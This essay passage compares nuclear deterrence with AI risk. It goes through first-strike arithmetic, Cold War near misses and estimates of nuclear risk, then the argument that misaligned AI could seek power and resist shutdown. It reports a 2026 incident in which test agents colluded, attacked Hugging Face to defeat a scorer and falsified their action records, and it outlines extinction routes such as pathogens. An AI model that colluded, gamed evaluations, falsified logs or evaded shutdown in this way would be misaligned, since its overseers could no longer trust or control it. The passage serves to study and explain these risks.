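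Larger arsenals can also help prevent an attack, if both sides have them. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 missiles left over to retaliate, and an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, or two at each target, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An enemy that only matched the country's missile numbers would fall further short as both arsenals grew, so an agreement to cut missile numbers could in theory make a first strike easier. The calculation assumes one warhead per missile. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads and could each threaten several silos, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

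### When a first strike would pay

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out this logic as a formula, drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell's work on nuclear crises. Suppose a government is considering a first strike that would cost I to launch. With probability p the strike disarms the enemy, and the government gains V. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the enemy retaliates and does damage D. The expected result is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If staying at peace is worth zero, the attack pays only if

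pV > I + (1 − p)D

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the attacker, launching the strike loses it 10, and retaliation after a failed strike would lose it another 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of success, the expected loss is 510, so the gain would have to exceed 510 ÷ 0.5, or 1,020, which is more than ten times what victory is worth. With the gain fixed at 100, the attack is worthwhile only if 1,100p > 1,010, where p is the probability of success, so p must be above about 0.92.

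The formula also shows why protecting weapons matters so much. An attacker with a 99% chance of disarming its enemy would strike unless retaliation could cause damage of at least 8,900. If the enemy hid enough submarines to lower that chance to 90%, the threat of 800 in damage would be enough to deter the attacker.

A real government would face a harder decision than this, partly because peace may not be worth zero. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks", and thought that Soviet leaders might one day find a surprise attack less dangerous than the alternatives, such as losing a smaller war or waiting for an American attack. If waiting carried a 20% chance of suffering damage of 1,000 in an enemy first strike, it would be worth −200, and attacking would be the better choice at any p above about 0.74. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to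 strike sooner and so makes waiting more dangerous. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether two rational players could be driven to war in this way, each mainly afraid that the other's fear would lead it to attack.

The formula also treats success as all or nothing. A real strike might destroy all but a few of the enemy's weapons, and the attacker might accept the damage those could do. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. An attacker that destroyed every enemy missile might still ruin its own harvests if its bombs set enough cities on fire and the higher estimates of the resulting soot are right. The formula also doesn't cover a war that nobody chose, such as one started by a false alarm.

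### Why the superpowers limited their defences

A shield against missiles is much more useful to a country that attacks first. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each and that one destroys 900 of the other's in a first strike. A shield that could do little against 1,000 missiles might stop most of the remaining 100. So although a shield kills nobody, it looks to a rival like preparation for a first strike, and it raises p in the formula.

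McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). In the September speech, McNamara described what he called an action-reaction phenomenon: if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel it out (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). Both countries would spend a fortune and be no safer. He nevertheless announced a lighter system in the same speech.

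The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It banned missile defences that covered a whole country or were based at sea, in the air or in space. According to FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could have one site to protect its capital and another to protect a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut the two sites to one. Allowing a defence of silos fits the theory, since Schelling had argued that a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a discouraging prospect, but that one that saved a large part of the retaliatory force could be enough for deterrence.

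President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* attributes the decision to a need for defences against terrorists and "rogue states". A government would have needed such defences less if it had trusted deterrence to work on these attackers.

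### Why retaliate once all is lost?

Suppose Soviet missiles have destroyed most American cities. The president could still order submarines at sea to kill tens of millions of Russians, but this would bring nobody back and might provoke another attack on the survivors. If Soviet leaders expected the president to reason like this, the submarines would not have deterred them.

Brodie gave part of an answer in 1946, when he wrote that retaliation need not be certain as long as the attacker believes there is a good chance of it. With the numbers used above and a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, attacking is no longer worthwhile once the chance that the survivors would fire back reaches 8%. An attacker would have to be more than 92% sure that they would not, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of officers who had just lost their families.

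A threat of nuclear war is even harder to believe when the provocation is small. The United States promised to defend West Berlin, but few would expect it to destroy the world over half a city. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other will not believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes believable, because the boat may now tip over whether anyone wants it to or not. Sending troops to Berlin could work in the same way, because fighting between the superpowers might escalate to nuclear war through panic, a misunderstanding or an officer acting alone, even if neither government chose it.

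Schelling's ideal version of such a threat was a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any day, and that its owner could not switch off until the enemy gave in. The risk has to be low enough that the owner dares to switch the box on. A 1% risk each week adds up to about 41% over a year, so the tactic makes sense only if the other side can comply quickly. The risk also has to be real, so a government that makes such threats in one crisis after another is playing Russian roulette, and Schelling noted that surviving one round does not show that the game is safe.

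A country can also take the decision to retaliate away from the leaders whom an enemy hopes to kill or paralyse. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters for the commanders of the country's missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy cannot know whether the letters tell them to fire.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes as semi-automated. If a nuclear strike cut off the country's leaders, the system would bypass the usual chain of command and give lower levels the authority to launch. Russia has reportedly kept it. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

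The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter other countries from attacking. It may instead have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch at the first sign of an attack, because they knew their country would retaliate even if they died.

### The five conditions of deterrence

These arguments show what has to be true for the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack:

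1. The victim can identify the attacker.
2. The attacker has something to lose.
3. Retaliation survives a first strike.
4. The attacker understands the threat and believes it.
5. Weapons act only on human orders, and people have time to think before giving them.

Brodie thought it preposterous that a country might not know who had bombed it. The world then had only two or three great powers, and an attack would follow a period of open hostility. For most of the Cold War, a large salvo of missiles crossing the Arctic towards Chicago could only have been Soviet. A bomb in the hold of a cargo ship would be much harder to trace, especially once several countries could build one. Schelling mentions the related danger that a third party might provoke a war between two enemies through an act that each would blame on the other.

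Soviet leaders had a great deal to lose, including the cities and factories they had rebuilt since 1945. Aiming missiles at cities cannot deter a terrorist group that has no territory. Its members may still care about their lives or their cause, and other states can threaten to retaliate against a government that shelters them. Brodie also worried about irresponsible or desperate rulers. He hoped that the prospect of retaliation would at least impress the generals whose support they needed.

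Polaris submarines are the classic example of a nuclear force that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union could not threaten nuclear retaliation, because only the United States had the bomb. A country with a few missiles at known sites can hardly threaten it either, because an attacker could destroy them first. Even submarines are safe only while nobody can find them, so some strategists worry that AI could locate them.

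McNamara's speech was itself part of the American deterrent, because it listed the country's weapons in public. He said that a potential attacker had to believe that the United States had the weapons and was willing to use them. Nuclear weapons may not deter an attacker who doubts that they will be used. In 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands, a territory of nuclear-armed Britain. The Argentine government doubted that Britain would fight for the islands at all, let alone use nuclear weapons over them.

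American bombers in the 1950s followed a "fail-safe" procedure that left the final decision to people. They could take off on a warning but had to turn back unless ordered to continue. This gave the president hours to discover a mistake. A ballistic missile crosses from one superpower to the other in about half an hour, and nobody can reliably call it back. Wohlstetter expected governments to demand much clearer evidence before firing one, which would make retaliation slower and less likely.

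The last condition conflicts with some of the others. Automatic retaliation is a more believable threat and is harder for a first strike to disable, but it removes the people who might recognize a false alarm. Wohlstetter saw a similar problem with scattering weapons widely, which would make them harder to destroy but would also loosen central control and make an accident more likely.

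## Whether deterrence worked or the world was lucky

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. According to Premise 2, deterrence is the reason. But those 81 years without nuclear war could also be explained by governments having no wish to attack, or by luck, so the length of the period does not show what caused it. Deterrence theory mainly concerns leaders who consider an attack and decide against it, but on several occasions the danger came from people who wrongly believed that an attack had already begun.

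### Four near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), exhausted batteries forced the submarine to surface that night. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. He thought war had started, so he ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

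Much of this comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Men who served on B-59 confirmed that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but his only known public statement, in 1997, described the emergency dive as something the captain could have ordered and left out his own part. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) gives another version, in which the Americans were still trying to force the submarine to the surface and Soviet rules required three senior officers to agree before it could fire. If that version is right, a rule against hasty launches worked as intended, whereas in Ketov's account the outcome depended partly on a man who happened to be standing on the stairs.

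The second near miss came on 9 November 1979, when computer screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a huge Soviet missile launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later US Secretary of Defense, on what followed. At three in the morning a military aide, William Odom, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, and soon rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

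Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this explanation, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had simulated an attack, the simulation somehow reached the live display, and nobody could later reproduce the fault. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

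Satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty display showed that this alarm was false, which is more reassuring than a blocked stairway. But the National Security Archive (2019) recounts that Odom argued that autumn against plans to launch missiles on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". In June 1980, a NORAD computer replaced some of the zeros in its routine messages with 2s, apparently because a 46-cent chip had failed. The messages then reported 2 incoming missiles and later 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that, with people checking the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that if a false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet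 missile test or a political crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was running an early-warning bunker near Moscow that night when the satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the glow of rocket engines and reported one American missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress how tense the period was, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov still reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

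Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, showed good judgement under great pressure, but he could not have launched any weapons himself. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, the leadership would probably have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible and then waited, which would have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983 but would not have been a nuclear war.

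Accounts differ most over a large rocket that Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high up and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin soon told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

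Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the rocket alarm the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) also quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, who rated the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the nuclear briefcase the next day. Several people had reasons to make the story dramatic, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the forces. The system's operators worked out within minutes that the rocket was no threat.

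B-59 looks the most dangerous of the four. The man who misread the situation had the weapon on board, and only a few people could have stopped him from launching it. In the other three cases, several more checks would have had to fail.

The peaceful outcome of all four is weak evidence of how close they came to war. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would have been about 6%. If each had carried a 10% chance, it would have been about 66%. So it is unlikely that every one was as close as the most alarming accounts suggest, but the record is consistent with an unacceptably high risk of war.

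### What 81 years can prove

If the chance of nuclear use is p each year, the chance of 81 years in a row without it is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out a yearly risk above about 3.6%, but not a lower one.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After n years with s events, it puts the chance of an event in the next year at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no events in 81 years, that is 1 in 83, or about 1.2%. The rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, but few people in 1945 would have thought a yearly risk of 90% as likely as one of 1%.

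The table shows how well different yearly risks fit the past, and what each would mean if it continued.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The record favours the lower figures. Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 0.1% and 2% equally likely should now put the odds at almost five to one in favour of 0.1%. But at a steady 1% a year, 81 years without nuclear use would be just slightly less likely than not, and the chance of nuclear use over the next century would be about 63%. As Scouras points out, any constant risk above zero makes nuclear use almost certain if it lasts long enough.

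These figures are for the use of any nuclear weapon, even a single small one. An all-out war must be less likely, and human extinction less likely still.

The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions, that every year carries the same risk and that the years are independent. A two-sided nuclear war was impossible before 1949, when the Soviet Union got the bomb. If President Kennedy was right that the chance of war in the Cuban crisis was at least one in three, 1962 alone carried at least as much risk as about 40 years at 1%. Today's deterrence involves more countries with very different arsenals, and Toton and Scouras, in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, consider its risk of failure much more uncertain. A frightening year can also make later ones safer, so the years are not independent. After the Cuban crisis, for example, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline.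 Scouras also objects to expressing the risk as a frequency, because one nuclear attack would greatly change the chance of another.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, proposes estimating the risk of nuclear use from chains of events, as engineers do for accidents at nuclear power stations. Suppose that a serious crisis between nuclear powers occurs once in 20 years, that one crisis in ten leads to fighting between them, and that one such fight in ten leads to nuclear use. The yearly risk is then 1 in 2,000. If the last two steps each have a one in three chance, the risk is 1 in 180, about eleven times as high. This method uses evidence from near misses, which a count of nuclear attacks leaves out. But nobody knows the right probabilities, and Hellman notes that a crisis, unlike a cooling pump, does not simply work or fail.

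### The missing witnesses

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, rejects some people's argument that humanity's survival is no evidence of how dangerous the Cold War was. The argument is that a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody alive today to consider the question. As the essay states it, nuclear war might have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of all possible worlds, and anyone alive now would still have been born in one of the others.

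Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculate how large such an error could be, mainly with natural disasters in mind. Suppose that a gigantic volcanic eruption had a probability P of happening during some past period, and that humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories that leave someone to look back, the proportion with an eruption is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

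If P is one half and Q is one tenth, survivors would find an eruption in their past only 1 time in 11. The real chance was one in two, so the historical record would make eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. This error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore do not trust estimates from history when the disaster would certainly have killed everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, and since it has lasted a long time, she concludes that the risk is probably low. A person on Earth has the same facts about its history, and Thomas sees no reason why living here should change the conclusion. He accepts that, at any given rate of eruptions, survivors will tend to find fewer in their past than that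 rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out. If he is right, the figures in the table need no correction for survivorship.

Nuclear war is a poor example of the problem because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors to record them. If humanity had a 99% chance of outlasting a war, Q would be 0.99 and the error in the example above would be about 0.5%. Even the worst scenario in the famine studies leaves about a billion people alive. Some of the error would return if we reasoned that a person picked at random is more likely to live in a crowded, peaceful world than among a billion survivors. Thomas also rejects that kind of reasoning, though he expects others to disagree.

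The survivorship objection does not apply to small attacks. If an American general had dropped one atomic bomb in Korea, almost everyone now alive would still have been born and would know about it, so survivorship cannot explain why none was dropped.

### Rival explanations of the peace

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made perhaps the boldest case for deterrence. He argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful, and that a fairly small force is enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive one. In 1981 he concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer. His defenders can argue that fear of nuclear war also helped end the near misses, since Arkhipov and Petrov knew the consequences of a mistake.

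Fear of retaliation does not explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate. The United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls the deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete". She argues that a norm developed against using the weapons at all, though she allows that luck played some part. Her *Stigmatizing the Bomb* traces the taboo partly to a worldwide protest movement against nuclear weapons, whose use she says has become "practically unthinkable".

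John Mueller, another American political scientist, thinks that the bomb made little difference. He argues that the leaders who came to power after 1945 remembered the Second World War and did not want another, with or without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had also come out of that war with much of what they wanted. Mueller compared starting another war to jumping out of a window. A fall from the fiftieth floor is more frightening to imagine than one from the fifth, but people who are reasonably happy with their lives will not jump from either. If he is right, the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that nuclear deterrence worked.

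Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist who studies nuclear crises, argues that officials and scholars overestimate how much control anyone had. He defines a disaster as avoided by luck if the measures meant to prevent it were not what prevented it. The blocked stairway on B-59 fits this definition, if Ketov's account is true. The satellites and radars that exposed the false alarm at NORAD do not, because finding such errors was part of their purpose.

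These explanations can all be partly true, because Waltz, Tannenwald and Mueller mainly explain why no leader chose to use nuclear weapons, while Pelopidas is more concerned with why nobody used them by mistake or in a panic.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The best evidence for deterrence would be records of a leader who wanted to attack a nuclear power but decided not to for fear of retaliation. Evidence for a taboo would be a leader rejecting a nuclear strike that was militarily useful and safe from retaliation, because it seemed wrong or because other countries would condemn it. Korea and Vietnam are imperfect tests for a taboo because the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons, supported the United States' opponents. Iraq in 1991 is a better test in that respect, but the United States was winning that war easily without nuclear weapons.

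Mueller's view would be hard to defend if Soviet archives showed that the leadership had seriously wanted to invade Western Europe and that only the American bomb had stopped it. His argument is also harder to apply to India and Pakistan, which have fought several times since 1947, most recently in May 2025. Deterrence has not kept the peace there, since they have fought even when both had nuclear weapons, though it may have kept the fighting small. After the 2025 clashes, Drèze (2025) warned in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path* against the "false assurances of safety" that deterrence offers. A follower of Waltz would point out that the fighting ended after four days. The episode can support either side, because nobody can test how it would have gone without nuclear weapons.

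Luck is the hardest explanation to test. One way is to ask whether other people in the same position would have acted differently. If almost any trained officer would have doubted an attack by five missiles, the Soviet Union was not lucky to have Petrov on duty. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown University, suggests comparing the close calls with cases in which leaders never came close to using nuclear weapons, to learn what makes their use more likely. He warns that secrecy makes any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so the known cases set only a lower limit on the danger. The officers of B-59's brigade tried to keep their story quiet for almost 40 years, and other navies and air forces may have similar stories.

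### What this does to premise 2

The evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 2. Deterrence probably made a deliberate attack on a nuclear power less likely, although Mueller may be right that few leaders wanted to make one. It could not prevent an attack made by mistake, whether because of a faulty chip or because a captain thought the war had begun. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear planning, argued that the safeguards against such mistakes weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States adopted the option of launching its missiles while under attack. One safeguard had been to wait for proof of an attack, and a country that plans to fire before the enemy's missiles land has less time to do that.

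If luck was a large part of why the world has avoided nuclear war, nuclear weapons and strong AI are less different than they seem, and there is more reason to be cautious about both. Governments could not count on another 81 years without nuclear war if they kept their present arsenals. Having survived the nuclear age would also be a poor reason to expect humanity to survive AI, since good luck with one technology does not carry over to the next.

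If Mueller is right, the long peace is weak evidence that threats can restrain anyone who badly wants to do something, including a government determined to build superintelligence. If Tannenwald is right, countries held back partly because protesters spent decades making nuclear weapons shameful to use. A similar taboo might restrain the people who build AI, but the nuclear taboo took years to form, and it began after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do.

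## Why an AI system more capable than people could threaten human survival

Premise 3, that strong AI could end humanity, is harder to test than the claim about nuclear weapons. Physicists have measured hundreds of nuclear explosions, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so most of the case for premise 3 is reasoning about what such a system would do. Since the summer of 2026, there has also been detailed evidence of existing AI systems going beyond their instructions to attack real targets.

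### What AI can do in December 2026

Whether today's best systems already count as strong AI depends on the definition. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts saw a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expectations have since shifted, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, much sooner than they did a few years ago. A few maintain that it is already here. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature in 2026 that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI is clear.

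In 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that AI already wrote as much as 30% of the company's code. AI can also do some of the work of AI research. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, are now crucial to building new models.

These systems do less well when answers are hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents carry out whole research projects and write them up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

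### The argument from misaligned goals

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the argument as a chain of premises, so that a reader can see exactly which one to doubt. Bostrom had supplied two of its main ideas ten years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defend the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. The versions differ in detail but share five steps:

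1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. The goals may not be the ones their makers intended.
4. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.
5. A more capable system could prevail over people who tried to stop it.

Companies and governments have strong reasons to build such systems. A machine that can do a skilled employee's job is worth a great deal of money, and a government that fears a rival will not want to be second. It is uncertain whether they can succeed. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits, where researchers reach what they thought was the top and find more mountain behind it. The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for example, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. This history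 is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when such systems will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence that they can't be built.

In this argument, pursuing a goal only means choosing actions that bring about some result, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a long project than for one that stops after every step to ask what to do next, so developers train systems to work towards distant results. But the classic examples involve a far more single-minded machine. In a version retold in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, an AI makes the million paper clips it was asked for, but because it can't be quite certain of its count, it converts the solar system into equipment for recounting them. The same essay points out that today's most advanced systems seem much more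 human. A system with many loosely held aims might never push one of them to such an extreme.

AI systems may develop unintended goals for two main reasons. Developers may specify the wrong objective, because the rewards they use in training are only a stand-in for what they want. Even with the right rewards, training shapes a system's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to spread their genes partly by giving them a taste for sugar, but whose descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

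Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a system's goals. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right, but it might discover this and not care. A better objection is that AI systems might learn human values as well as they have learned other complicated things. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of human faces, which are easy to get wrong, yet AI systems have learned to draw them convincingly from examples. But a system can know what people value without being motivated by it, and testing may not reveal the difference. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

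The fourth step, Bostrom's other main idea, is that a system with almost any final goal has some reason to stay switched on, keep its goals from being changed, become more intelligent and acquire resources. Such a system could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill lies where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

But a system could have some reason to seek power without having enough reason to try. Anyone who wants money has a reason to rob a bank, yet most people find a job easier and safer. A system with a modest goal, or one it must reach within days, would gain little from trying to take over the world and might lose everything if it failed. This objection is strong only while an attempt would probably fail, and a more capable system would be more likely to succeed.

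An AI system might win a conflict with people because it could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for, all working faster than people. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, since it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They compare humans controlling a hostile superintelligence to gorillas controlling humans. AI Impacts replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that companies had taken over the world, since a large company can do far more than any individual and pursues profit, which is not quite what humanity wants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because companies are made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign.

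Carlsmith would count it as an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took control of the future away from humanity, even if people lived on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, mainly as a side effect of a superintelligence using the Earth's resources for something else.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. With less evidence than there is now, she thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it was zero.

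### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were, by mistake, impossible to complete. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The damage was to computer systems, including some of OpenAI's own.

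OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the testing organisation METR, found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat.

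Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then.

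One of the three, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. She thinks agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control as the company handed over more of its work. A reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents in the incident were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating and hiding information helped them do it.

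The simpler interpretation fits the evidence at least as well, but it does little to weaken the argument. The third and fourth steps predict that a system will pursue a slightly wrong goal, such as a passing score, and take forbidden actions that help achieve it. The investigation does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had plans that outlasted the test. The evidence also has gaps, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

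OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No customer was using that prototype, but the incident shows that a system can do harm before anyone decides whether it is safe to release. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

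The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident that month. Rendall and colleagues cite its report and the reports on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them earn a reward.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

In the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a team at RAND, where Wohlstetter had studied the vulnerability of bombers, examined whether and how an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer (2025), explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for such a scenario.

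Vermeer's team considered nuclear war first. They thought that some people would probably survive even if an AI system somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The famine studies also suggest that some people would survive.

The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI system would have to find and kill in some other way.

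Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to organise their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed by any route:

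- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The team thought each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. But it could not rule out extinction, because someone might build a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

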